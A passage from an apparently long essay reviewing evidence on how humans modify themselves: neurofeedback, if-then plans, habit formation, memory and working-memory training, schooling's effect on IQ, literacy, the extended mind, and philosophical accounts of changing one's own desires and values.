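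In *Volitional control of individual neurons in the human brain*, Patel, Katz and colleagues (2021) asked 11 epilepsy patients to raise a square on a screen by making one neuron fire faster. The researchers chose neurons without first finding out what made them fire, and gave the patients no advice on how to control them. The patients improved in 10 of 17 sessions, each with a different neuron. In those 10 sessions, the neuron's firing also became less correlated with that of its neighbours, which suggests that the patients weren't just making the whole area more active.

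The result is compatible with Sadtler's, because a person can raise one neuron's firing without breaking the correlations among ninety. It shows that people can learn to influence a neuron without knowing what it responds to or starting with a strategy. This is closer to trial-and-error learning from reward than to using a representation of one's own brain. One paralysed man improved through a more familiar kind of practice, typing by attempting to move his fingers. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that his speed rose from 30–40 characters a minute to 110, while the design of the software stayed the same.

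### Neurofeedback and sham feedback

Neurofeedback gives people a live signal of their own brain activity so that they can learn to change it. *Learning to operate an imagined speech Brain-Computer Interface* (Bhadra, Giraud and Marchesotti, 2025) reports that 15 people trained to control an interface by imagining syllables improved over five days. A further experiment indicated that they needed continuous feedback. In *Voluntary control of intracortical oscillations for reconfiguration of network activity* (Corlier, Valderrama and colleagues, 2016), seven surgical patients learned to produce brain rhythms of four to eight cycles a second at will.

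Some companies and clinics sell neurofeedback as a treatment, most often for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Researchers test it against sham feedback, in which the signal comes from a recording or from someone else's brain. In 2021 Eugene Arnold and colleagues reported a trial that compared real and sham feedback in about 140 children. Both groups improved considerably, by about the same amount. Samuel Westwood and colleagues later combined 38 trials with nearly 2,500 participants. When the people rating the symptoms probably didn't know who had received neurofeedback, its average benefit was 0.04 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. The best-established methods did a little better, at about 0.2.

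People can change a brain signal without the change doing them much good. The signal might not be a cause of their symptoms, or they might control it only while the equipment is on. Some changes may outlast the training, though. When 20 people in an experiment practised raising and lowering the activity of movement areas, scans of the fibres that connect the brain's two halves changed in opposite directions. This finding may not replicate, because small scanning studies of mindfulness also reported structural changes that a larger study did not find.

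### Plans that start with "if"

Without a brain interface, people have to work with their actions and surroundings. One of the simplest methods is an implementation intention, a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". A woman who wants to floss might decide, "If I put down my toothbrush, I will pick up the floss." The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, who developed the idea, thinks such plans work because the cue comes to mind more easily and then triggers the action with little thought.

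In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of if-then plans and found that making them improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. That would move an average person to about the 74th percentile of people who hadn't made such plans. Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer updated the analysis in 2024 with 642 tests. The average effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the type of outcome, and were larger when people were strongly motivated and rehearsed their plans.

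These are large effects for something that takes a minute, but they don't appear everywhere. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) asked gym members to plan the days and times of their workouts for the next two weeks, and those members went no more often than others. A plan can help someone remember to floss, but it doesn't make exercise less tiring or free up time for it.

An implementation intention links one response to one cue, so it changes a local rule. The change is clearly reflective, because the person has the desired link in mind before forming it. If the change lasts only a week, though, it is barely self-modification.

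### How long habits take

People usually have to repeat a new behaviour to make it a lasting habit. In 2010 Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked 96 volunteers to choose something to eat, drink or do after the same cue every day, such as drinking a glass of water after breakfast. For 12 weeks, the volunteers rated how automatic the behaviour felt. The ratings typically rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The median time to get within 5 per cent of the final level was 66 days, but individual times ranged from 18 days to an estimated 254. Missing one day had little effect on habit formation.

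The curve resembles the one in the conditioning example, where each trial closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. If automaticity starts at zero and takes 66 days to reach 95 per cent of its final level, each day closes about 4.4 per cent of the remaining gap, and half the gain comes in about the first 15 days. The fastest volunteer would close about 15 per cent a day and the slowest about 1.2 per cent.

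The 66-day figure has become a popular rule of thumb, but it comes only from the 39 people whose ratings fitted the curve well. In 2024 Ben Singh and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of health habits and found medians of 59 to 66 days but means of 106 to 154 days, because some people took far longer than most. People can choose which habit to form but have little control over how fast it forms.

Habits also depend on where people are. Wendy Wood and colleagues followed students who moved to a new university and found that habits such as exercising tended to last only if the new setting was similar to the old one.

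### Quitting smoking

Stopping a rewarding habit is usually harder than starting a harmless one. In 2004 John Hughes and colleagues reviewed studies of smokers who tried to quit without treatment. Most relapsed within eight days, and only 3 to 5 per cent were still not smoking six to twelve months later. These smokers knew which habit they wanted to change, and many had good reasons to change it, so they didn't relapse for lack of self-knowledge.

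Former smokers outnumber current smokers in the United States, and many of them quit without help. They can succeed because they can keep trying. If every attempt had a 4 per cent chance of success, a smoker would need 17 attempts to have a 50 per cent chance of quitting. Real attempts aren't independent, but Michael Chaiton and colleagues (2016) estimated that a smoker may make 30 or more before succeeding. Studying single attempts therefore makes people look much less capable of changing than studying their whole lives would.

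### Changing how one deals with thoughts

People have some control over their thoughts, but trying to push a thought away can backfire. In 1987 Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to try not to think of a white bear for five minutes, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. The students rang it repeatedly, and when Wegner then told them to think about the bear, they thought about it more than students who hadn't first tried to avoid it.

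Suppression can work better with practice. Zulkayda Mamat and Michael Anderson (2023) trained 120 people online for three days to stop themselves imagining particular events. Those who practised on events they feared found them less vivid afterwards and felt less anxious, and the thoughts did not generally come back more strongly. Participants were given reminders of specific events and had to stop the thought as it arose, whereas Wegner's students had to keep checking that they weren't thinking of a bear.

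Metacognitive therapy, developed by the psychologist Adrian Wells, tries to change how people respond to unpleasant thoughts. Suppose a man keeps worrying that he will lose his job. Standard cognitive behavioural therapy might have him examine how likely that is. A metacognitive therapist would ask why he keeps worrying. He may believe that worrying keeps him prepared, and also that he can't stop. The therapist might ask him to notice the thought, leave it alone, and put off any worrying until a set 15 minutes in the evening. If he manages this, he has evidence that he can control his worrying and, if nothing bad follows, that he didn't need to worry.

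Like the change in Koch's therapy example, this revises a control rule. The man used to go over any threatening thought until he felt certain, and now he lets it pass. The new rule applies to worries about his health or his children as well as his job, so one change can affect many thoughts. The change is also reflective, because he makes it by examining a belief about his own thinking.

Hans Nordahl and colleagues (2018) treated 60 people with generalised anxiety disorder, and 65 per cent of those who had metacognitive therapy recovered, compared with 38 per cent of those who had cognitive behavioural therapy. Pia Callesen and colleagues (2020) studied 174 people with depression and found recovery rates of 74 per cent with metacognitive therapy and 52 per cent with cognitive behavioural therapy. Wells was an author of both papers, however, and therapies often do better in trials run by people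 who believe in them. The trials also can't show that patients recovered because their beliefs about worry changed, since feeling better may make worry seem less necessary or easier to control. Even so, they are some of the best evidence that adults can deliberately change how they generally handle their thoughts, although these patients had a therapist's help.

### Why most control is indirect

The woman who wants to floss can't strengthen the relevant synapses by deciding to, but she can leave the floss beside her toothbrush, make a plan and repeat the action each night. Over several weeks, the repetition strengthens those synapses through learning rules that she neither perceives nor chooses. Sakellaridi's participant also controlled her neurons indirectly, by changing where she aimed, though her neurons responded within seconds.

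Arranging a situation to avoid temptation can also work better than resisting it. Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht (2017) contacted 159 students several times a day for a week and checked at the end of the term whether they had met their goals. Students who had experienced fewer temptations had made more progress, but students who had tried harder to resist temptation had not. This is a correlation, and some students may simply have enjoyed pursuing their goals. But it suggests that people who seem to have strong self-control may often just face fewer temptations.

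Changing the situation doesn't always change the person. A man who stops eating biscuits because he no longer keeps any at home may start again as soon as someone brings him a packet. He has modified himself only if the weeks without biscuits have weakened his habit or craving.

### Are people strategic about changing themselves?

People don't always use the methods they have. Anna Salamon, a writer on rationality, argued in *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010) that people seldom choose the actions that would best achieve their stated goals. She was responding to an example of a would-be comedian who tries to improve by watching reruns of a Garfield cartoon. Salamon compared such failures to an eight-year-old failing a calculus test. Most possible answers are wrong, so the child will fail unless something guides him to the right ones. Likewise, most things a person could do about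 a goal won't achieve it, and having the goal isn't enough to lead her to the few that will.

In her view, people mostly act from habit, impulse or convenience, or do something that merely feels connected to the goal. They could ask how they would know if they had succeeded, look for what has worked for others, and test different methods, but they rarely do so without prompting. She also thought that abstract reasoning only weakly motivates people. Someone can understand that exercise would help her without feeling any more drawn to it. *Humans are not automatically strategic inner work edition* extends the argument to people trying to improve their own mental and emotional states, who might be expected to be more strategic than most.

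The research on if-then plans supports Salamon. Asking people to write down when and how they will act on a goal often helps, and it should make little difference if they had already worked this out. The smokers' experience supports her point about motivation, because they still had cravings after they understood the reasons to quit. But people don't always miss their goals because of a bad strategy, since a smoker can choose a sensible method, follow it carefully and still relapse.

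Acting from habit can be strategic, although Salamon makes the two sound like opposites. A woman may floss out of habit because she once planned to. Reconsidering the decision every evening would be wasteful, and comparing methods takes time that she could spend using one of them. The word "automatically" is important in Salamon's claim because, although the evidence fits her view that people don't reliably look for good ways to change themselves, it also shows that they can use such methods when someone suggests them, and that some keep trying until they find one that works.

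## Improving one's own abilities by training, schooling and culture

People take memory courses, play brain-training games and go back to college because they want to think better. Most get better at what they practise, but it is harder to tell whether they also get better at learning or thinking in general.

### How to tell better learning from more learning

Koch's transfer test can help show whether training has changed only a local rule or how a person learns. In the first case, she should be better at the practised task but learn other things much as before. In the second, the difference should show up across several tasks, including new ones.

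Suppose a woman spends 600 hours learning Spanish. If she has also found a better way to memorise vocabulary, she should learn Hungarian faster than she would have before, but if she has gained only Spanish, Hungarian will take her just as long. Italian would be a poor test of whether she has become better at learning languages, because so many Italian words resemble Spanish ones that she would learn it quickly either way.

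When practising one task improves performance on another, psychologists call this near transfer if the tasks are similar and far transfer if they aren't. Neither directly measures how deep the change was. A person could acquire a new way of learning that works for only one kind of material, as the most famous memory trainee in psychology seems to have done.

### The runner who remembered 80 digits

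*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reported that a man who could at first repeat 7 digits after hearing them once, which is about average, could repeat 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes the training. An experimenter read out one digit a second. If the man repeated them all correctly, the next list was one digit longer, and if he made a mistake, it was one digit shorter.

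By the fourth day he could remember 8 or 9 digits and said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day he got past 10. He was a very good college distance runner, and he had begun to think of the digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later turned digits that couldn't be times into ages or dates. He also organized his groups of three or four digits into larger groups, and eventually organized those into even larger ones, which let him recall them in order.

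The researchers tested this explanation by changing the lists. When he was averaging 16 digits, they gave him lists that he couldn't turn into running times, and his span fell by about 20 per cent. When they gave him lists in which every group of digits could be a running time, it rose by more than 25 per cent.

His short-term memory did not improve. He never put more than four digits in a coded group, and his span for consonants stayed the same. When he recited the alphabet for 20 seconds before recalling a list, he lost only the last few digits, so the others must already have been in long-term memory. Chase and Ericsson concluded that people can reliably hold only three or four items in short-term memory, however much they practise.

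The runner had also changed how he learned digits, although the failure to transfer to letters makes the change look local. After an hour's session, beginners remember almost none of the digits. After about 125 days of practice, he could usually recall some 80 per cent of the groups, and when the researchers had him keep trying for an hour, he recalled all but one. He had changed a control rule, though a very narrow one, by acquiring a procedure for getting any string of digits into long-term memory, much as Harlow's monkeys acquired one for learning about any pair of objects.

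It was also largely reflective, because he invented the codes and decided before each list how he would group it. His method was essentially complete after about 100 hours, but his span kept growing long after that. Chase and Ericsson think it kept growing because he got faster at coding and retrieving the digits. His own reports were little help in checking this, because people can't observe the speed of their mental operations well. So some of the later improvement happened without his knowing how.

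### Memory athletes and brain training

In *Mnemonic training reshapes brain networks to support superior memory*, Dresler, Shirer and colleagues (2017) studied 23 of the world's best memory athletes, who compete at memorising things such as packs of cards. Many of them use the method of loci, imagining each item at a landmark along a familiar route and later retracing the route in their minds. Goldman reports in *Memorization tool bulks up brain’s internal connections, scientists say* that 17 of the athletes recalled an average of nearly 71 words from a list of 72, while untrained people recalled about 40. Ordinary people can learn a similar skill fairly quickly.

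The researchers then divided 51 beginners into three groups. One group practised the method of loci for six weeks, another did a different kind of memory training, and the third did nothing. The British Neuroscience Association's *How to super-size your memory* reports that the first group practised for 30 minutes a day and went from remembering about 27 words to more than 60. They did about as well with a new list four months later. Their resting brain activity also came to resemble the athletes' more closely. The other two groups showed no such gains.

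The new list shows that the beginners had learned a method rather than just memorised some words, but it was still a list of words. William Shirer, one of the study's lead authors, told Goldman that memory athletes say their skill doesn't help them in the rest of their lives, and that they lose their car keys as often as anyone else. That is only an anecdote, but it makes sense, since people don't picture an imaginary route every time they put down their keys. Children who trained for 22 days in turning digits into images also improved their short-term memory, but with limited benefit elsewhere, according to *Mnemonic-trained brain tuning to a regular odd-even pattern subserves digit memory*.

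Working-memory training is meant to enlarge working memory, the ability to hold a few things in mind and do something with them, such as adding up prices in a shop. People use this ability in reasoning, reading and arithmetic, so enlarging it might improve all three. Trainees usually practise computer tasks that get harder as they improve.

In *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* gives the average benefits, in standard deviations, over groups that did some other activity. The last column below converts them into the share of the comparison group that an average trained person would outscore.

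| Type of test | Benefit | Share outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks like those practised | about 0.8 | 79% |
| Other working-memory tasks | about 0.3 | 62% |
| Reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic | under 0.1 | under 54% |

Studies that found larger gains in working memory did not find larger gains in reasoning and reading, which they should have if working memory were the link. Even the middle row may be optimistic. In *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, a randomised trial, people got better at the tasks they practised for six weeks, but on other tests of working memory and intelligence they improved no more than people who had done no training. Several scores rose equally in both groups, probably because everyone was taking the tests for a second time.

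A longer course of the same exercises would probably not produce much broader gains. Training in many of these studies lasted only about 10 hours, which is very little time to change an ability that is stable for most of adult life. But the runner's gains were also narrow after more than 230 hours of practice, as were those of London's taxi trainees after thousands of hours.

### What a year of school does

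Unlike these courses, schooling teaches many subjects over many years. People with more schooling score higher on IQ tests, which have an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, but this could be because children who do well on such tests tend to stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets, covering more than 600,000 people, in which researchers had used one of three designs to separate this explanation from an effect of schooling itself.

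| Design | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| Compare people with different amounts of schooling, adjusting for an earlier test | 1.2 |
| Compare people before and after a change in how long children must stay in school | 2.1 |
| Compare children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

Norway provides a good example of the policy-change design. In the 1960s it added two years of compulsory schooling, in some districts earlier than in others. Researchers compared young men's scores on the army's entrance test and estimated a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling.

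The gain of 5.2 points comes from children aged about ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether it lasted into adulthood. The effects of policy changes seemed to last, with no significant decline in people tested at ages up to 71. Multiplying any of these figures by twelve years of school would be a mistake, because nobody has shown that each year adds as much as the one before.

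The smallest estimate may be too high. Suppose two ten-year-olds both score 110, but one would usually score 115 and had a bad day, while the other would usually score 105 and was lucky. The first child is more likely to go to university and to score higher as an adult, even if university does nothing for intelligence. Researchers who treat the children as equal will credit university with the difference. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) corrected for such errors in data on people born in Britain in 1970. Its estimate for higher education was 0.4 points a year, compared with the usual figure of about 1. That estimate relies on a short numeracy test to measure adult intelligence, so it isn't precise either, but errors in childhood scores affect every study of this design.

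### Many skills or one general ability

School clearly does more to raise IQ scores than teach the answers. In the studies of starting dates, an extra year of school raised scores by 6.2 points on subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and by 3.8 points on tests of abilities that schools teach less directly, such as reasoning and speed. These gains transferred much more widely than those from any of the training courses.

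Schooling could raise test scores without improving a general ability behind all the tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists describe this overlap as general intelligence, or *g*. Suppose a reasoning puzzle depends on *g* twice as much as a copying-speed test. If schooling raised *g*, it should raise puzzle scores about twice as much as copying-speed scores, but if it taught separate skills, the gains needn't follow that pattern.

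In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) examined whether education was linked to general intelligence (*g*) or to separate skills. They studied 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11, and who took ten different tests at about 70. A model linking education to separate skills fitted better than models in which it acted through *g*. Education was linked to scores on seven of the ten tests. The other three involved repeating digits backwards, putting letters and numbers in order, and remembering a sequence of positions. All three require holding a few items in mind, an ability that the runner's training also left unchanged.

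The effects may differ in younger people. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) used the starting-date design with 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved working memory as well as knowledge and reasoning. This design isolates cause and effect better because a child's exact birthday is more or less arbitrary. The improvement in working memory may fade over the following sixty years, or children who have spent longer in class may just be better at following test instructions.

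Schooling gives some support to Baum's view that culture changes thought itself. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that pupils may pick up strategies that help with unfamiliar problems, and that school may demand more memory and reasoning than alternatives such as an early job. Learning many useful strategies could improve performance on many tasks without improving any single general ability.

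The policy changes are good evidence that an extra year of school can improve pupils' minds a good deal, because governments required the year and the pupils didn't choose it. That lack of choice also makes it hard to count the gains as self-modification. An adult who enrols in a course might gain in the same way, but these studies didn't test that.

### Reflecting on how one decides

Frederic Becker and colleagues (2023) tracked what people looked at while making decisions, and found that systematically reflecting on their own decision-making helped people discover more far-sighted strategies. For example, a far-sighted person choosing between two jobs would consider where each might lead in ten years before comparing starting salaries.

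Koch cites this as evidence that people can revise a decision strategy and not just a particular response. A strategy governs many choices, so revising it changes a control rule, and the person's view of her own thinking plays a part in that change. To show that she now decides differently in general, one would want to see her plan further ahead in a different kind of decision without being prompted to reflect.

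### What reading does to a brain

Learning to read is one of the clearest cases of a cultural invention changing how people process information. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, of whom 10 couldn't read, 22 had learned as adults, and 31 had learned as children.

Better readers showed a stronger response to written words in an area on the underside of the left hemisphere, and written sentences activated much of their brain's speech network. Some of their early visual areas also responded more strongly to patterns other than writing, and spoken language produced more activity in an area that processes speech sounds. Most of these changes also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults.

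In Dehaene's study, the brain area that responded to words responded slightly less to faces in people who could read. A later study in India, led by Alexis Hervais-Adelman (2019), found no such loss, so it is unclear whether words compete with faces for space there. The area was already good at recognising complicated shapes, and reading gives it new ones to recognise. This fits Makin and Krakauer's view that learning mostly builds on what a brain region already does.

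People seem to learn to break speech into single sounds by learning an alphabet, not from schooling or literacy in general. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues asked Portuguese adults to remove the first sound from made-up words, as in turning "plock" into "lock". Those who had never learned to read mostly failed, while those who had learned as adults did much better. Charles Read and colleagues (1986) found that Chinese adults who could read only traditional characters also struggled, while those who had also learned an alphabetic spelling system did well.

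An adult who signs up for a literacy class is modifying herself on purpose. But she wants to read letters and forms, and probably doesn't know that learning to read will also change how she hears words.

### Whether people learn how to think from each other

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that children acquire imitation, theory of mind and even language in a similar way to reading. Writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people couldn't read until recently, so humans can't have evolved a special brain mechanism for reading. Children build one from more general abilities, with a lot of help. In her view, genes supply a few basics, such as an interest in other people and a powerful capacity for learning by association, and culture supplies many of the mechanisms of thought as well as the things people think about.

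Some of the best evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf people began to create a new sign language in the 1970s. Its first users had few signs for mental states such as knowing and believing. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found that, as adults, these first users were worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do. Two years later, they had learned more of these signs and did better on the test.

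Only a small number of people took part, and the signs may instead have helped them use an ability they already had or understand the test. Yudkowsky's comparison with vision also applies here, because every normal human community has talked about what people think and want, and genes could have come to rely on such talk. Heyes is clearly right about reading, where this reply doesn't work, but her case is less certain for abilities that people have everywhere.

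In 2020 Heyes and several colleagues, including Stephen Fleming, extended the argument to metacognition. They suggested that people learn from others how to interpret their feelings of confidence and when to trust those feelings. A father who says "You don't look very sure" to a hesitating child is teaching her what that feeling means. If they are right, people get part of their ability to reflect on their own minds from others. So far this is more of a research proposal than an established finding.

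### The rise and fall of IQ scores

If culture improves thinking, one might expect IQ scores to rise as schooling and technology spread. In the 1980s James Flynn showed that they had risen in many countries. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and estimated an average gain of about 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013. The gains were about twice as large on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material as on tests of knowledge.

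Taken literally, these figures mean that an average person in 1909 would score about 71 today, which psychologists would now associate with serious learning difficulties. Since people in 1909 ran farms and railways, their general intelligence can't have been that low. Flynn thought that people had since become used to classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases. If you ask what a dog and a rabbit have in common, a modern person says they are both mammals, while someone a century ago might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, a sensible answer that earns fewer points.

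Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) found that, in several datasets, the gains in test scores didn't follow the pattern that a rise in the underlying abilities would produce. This suggests that part of the change was in how people dealt with particular tests. As with schooling, the gains were spread across many tests but didn't reflect a rise in general ability.

Scores have since fallen in some countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) studied more than 700,000 Norwegian men who took the army's test. Scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and declined among those born later. Both trends also appeared when the researchers compared brothers, so they can't be due to a change in which families have more children. Something in the environment was responsible, but the researchers didn't identify it. Changes in schools, in how people spend their free time, or in how well an old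 test suits modern teenagers could have contributed.

Nobody planned the rise or the fall, and people noticed them only after psychologists compared decades of results. If a society was modifying its members' minds, it was doing so without knowing it, and the decline shows that the change wasn't always an improvement.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a mind can include things outside the head. They imagined two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

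Clark and Chalmers don't think every book on a shelf is part of its owner's mind. In their example, Otto always has his notebook with him, gets information from it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote the entries because he accepted them at the time. Many people's phones now meet most of these conditions.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, among the best-known critics, object that something can help a person think without being part of her thinking. A notebook also works very differently from a memory. If Inga hears that a burst pipe has flooded 53rd Street, she may immediately worry about the museum's paintings, while Otto has to open his notebook to make the connection.

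If Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, each new entry is a small modification of Otto. On this view, his decision to start carrying the notebook was a larger and clearly reflective modification, because he knew his memory was failing and changed how he stores information in general. But these are modifications of Otto together with his notebook, and his brain hasn't become any better at remembering.

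### Who is doing the modifying

Whether culture counts as self-modification also depends on where the boundary is drawn. An adult who joins a literacy class modifies herself, even though she needs a teacher and an alphabet that other people invented. She chose the change because she knew what she couldn't do, and it lasts after the class ends. Pope has this sort of case in mind when he says that people can choose their own training data.

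A six-year-old in the same position hasn't chosen anything. Her own brain does the learning, so the change is partly her own work, but her parents and the state decided on its direction. If we count the child, her parents and the state as one group, that group has modified itself. Norway's decision to lengthen schooling was fairly reflective at the group level, because politicians considered what young people knew, wanted them to know more, and changed the law.

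Other cultural changes are self-modification only in a weak sense, because a society can change itself in these ways without anyone in it understanding what is changing. No one set out to raise scores on reasoning tests, and if Heyes is right, no one designed theory of mind. Useful ways of thinking may have spread much as useful genes do, because the people who had them did better or taught more children.

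### How deep culture goes

A practised reader can't help reading the words on a cereal packet, and learning to read has also altered how she hears speech. Reading is a good counterexample to the view, in Yudkowsky's protected-level argument, that writing and science are shallow changes, much like Bayes's theorem, which people have to remember to apply.

Still, ordinary synaptic learning could produce everything that Dehaene saw. None of this evidence shows that reading or schooling changes the brain's basic learning rules, so Yudkowsky could accept all of it. He would have to give up only the suggestion that learning leaves the rest of the mind working as before.

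Culture can also help people get around a mental limit without removing it. Very few people can multiply 4,738 by 6,291 in their heads, because they can't keep track of the intermediate results. An eleven-year-old with pencil and paper can do it by working on a couple of digits at a time and keeping the rest on the page. The child's working memory is no larger, but its size hardly matters for this task. The runner's codes did the same for strings of digits, and writing does it for any task that people can break into steps and put on paper.

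Teaching helps much less with the parts of thinking that people can't write down as steps, such as noticing which of a hundred facts is the important one. People seem to improve at these mainly through long experience in one field, which they can't pass on as they can a method. When Chase and Ericsson recruited a second runner and taught him the first runner's system for memorizing digits, he learned it easily but still needed 286 practice sessions to reach the point where he could recall 68 digits.

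## Changing one's own values and character

Changing what one wants from life, or what one is like, seems more fundamental than learning a skill. A person can learn to read, or to remember 80 digits, and still want the same things. Philosophers have long disagreed about how anyone could make such a fundamental change on purpose, and in the past decade or so psychologists have run experiments with people who are trying to change their own personalities.

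### Wanting to want something else

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what makes someone a person is the structure of her will, not her intelligence. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, sets out his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A person's will consists of the first-order desires that move her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and it is a second-order volition if she also wants that first-order desire to move her to act. A doctor who treats addicts would have a second-order desire without a second-order volition if he wanted to feel their craving in order to understand it, but didn't want it to make him take the drug.

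Frankfurt imagined three people with the same addiction. The unwilling addict has both a craving and a desire to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain but never does. The wanton addict doesn't care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted, and if his craving faded he would try to get it back. Frankfurt thought that none of them has free will, because none of them has a will that depends on what he wants it to be, even though the willing addict happens to have the craving he would have chosen.

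Free will in Frankfurt's sense is close to the ability to change oneself through reflection, since a person's view of her own desires has to affect which of them she acts on. But a smoker who turns down one cigarette has changed only which desire she acts on that afternoon, and has not yet changed her values or character.

Real addicts are less helpless than the ones Frankfurt describes. Many eventually quit, as many smokers do, often for ordinary reasons such as money or family. In *Do addicts have free will?*, Heyman (2017) proposes to test whether quitting is voluntary by checking whether drug use responds to its benefits and drawbacks. According to *The Addict in Us all*, everyone, addicted or not, has desires that persist after they have judged the object worthless, because one brain system makes things attractive regardless of what the person thinks of them.

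Pomona College's course notes on Frankfurt raise the question of why one should stop at second-order desires. If a desire isn't fully mine until I endorse it, perhaps the endorsement isn't mine until I endorse that too. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, makes a similar objection. The endorsement might also be a by-product of the desire. *The notion of free will and its ethical relevance for decision-making capacity* gives the example of someone whose hunger and happy childhood memories have led her to believe she should be allowed one ice cream a week. Frankfurt would reply that having causes doesn't make a desire unfree. That may be right about freedom, but if the craving produced her belief, it would be wrong to credit her reflection with any change.

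### When a desire becomes a reason

In her lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Christine Korsgaard argues that an animal acts on its desires, whereas a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. She also tries to say where this questioning stops, arguing that a desire that survives it becomes a reason.

Korsgaard's example is a lawyer whose rich client has left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later will that leaves it all to a worthless nephew, and she could easily destroy it. She would disapprove of herself for doing so. But she also believes that people disapprove of injustice only because it usually does harm, and destroying this will would do good. So she decides that her disapproval is no reason to hold back. Korsgaard then asks why the lawyer should give more weight to the good it would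 do, since her concern for that good is also an inclination she can question.

Korsgaard answers that the questioning ends in a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself, such as mother, friend or psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who feels like gossiping about a patient can reject the impulse because a psychiatrist doesn't do that. On this view no adult can be quite like Frankfurt's wanton, because even someone who follows every whim is treating each whim as a reason, and so has adopted a principle about which desires to act on.

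Korsgaard probably draws the line between humans and other animals too sharply, since Hampton's monkeys seemed to monitor their own memories. She is more careful about how much reflection can do, writing that it has authority over us but not "irresistible power". Her theory explains why smokers ought to resist a craving they have rejected on reflection, but not how they could get rid of it.

### Checking a mind with the same mind

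In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith argued that other philosophers expect far too much of reflection. A *Book review* (2015) in the journal *Mind* describes the process he was criticising, in which a person keeps believing that it will rain only if she also believes that she has good reasons to. Kornblith objected that if the first belief needs checking because it might be wrong, so does the belief about her reasons, and so on for ever. The checking also relies on psychological processes that are no more trustworthy than the ones it is supposed to check. When people look into why they believe something, they often invent a respectable reason and become more confident in the belief.

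The regress is the weaker half of this argument, because a check can be useful without being perfect. Suppose a woman has 100 beliefs, 20 of them false. On reflection she drops 12 of the false ones and 8 of the true ones. She now has 72 true beliefs and 8 false ones, so reflection has raised the share that are true from 80 to 90 per cent despite its mistakes. If she had dropped a fifth of each kind, she would have 64 true beliefs and 16 false ones, and the share would still be 80 per cent. Kornblith's case therefore depends on whether people who reflect can tell true beliefs from false ones better than chance. People manage this when they judge their own answers on simple tests, but the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings did not.

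Ambardekar, in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, accepts Kornblith's evidence for the sake of argument but replies that it concerns people who reflect alone. A friend who hears my reasons may notice that I made them up. This is a good reply, although friends often share each other's prejudices.

Reflection can also go wrong when a person reasons well from a bad standard. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is theft. He resolves to turn Jim in, finds he can't, and decides he must be wicked. Huck's sympathy for Jim is better than the principle he judges it by. If he had been able to edit his desires to match his considered judgement, he would have removed the sympathy.

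### By which standard?

Huck would have to judge the standard by which he judges everything else, and it isn't obvious how anyone can do that. Koch calls this difficulty the evaluative lock. Suppose a man who cares above all about money wonders whether to care more about his family. If he approves the change because contented fathers earn more, he is still judging by money. If he approves it because it would make him happier, he was already using happiness as a standard, which raises the question of how happiness ranks against money. In neither case has he revised his highest standard by reflecting on it.

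Changing one's values by reflection is hardest for someone with a single supreme standard, but Koch thinks people probably have several standards, which sometimes conflict. A woman who values success, loyalty and honesty can use honesty to question what she has done for success. Years later, a new concern for fairness may lead her to question her loyalties, and later still she may come to think that honesty matters less than kindness. Some of her standards stay fixed at each step, but none of the original ones need survive in the end. This seems to be the most promising way for a person to change her values deeply by reflection, though Koch leaves open what makes her the same person at the end.

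### Leaping and aspiring

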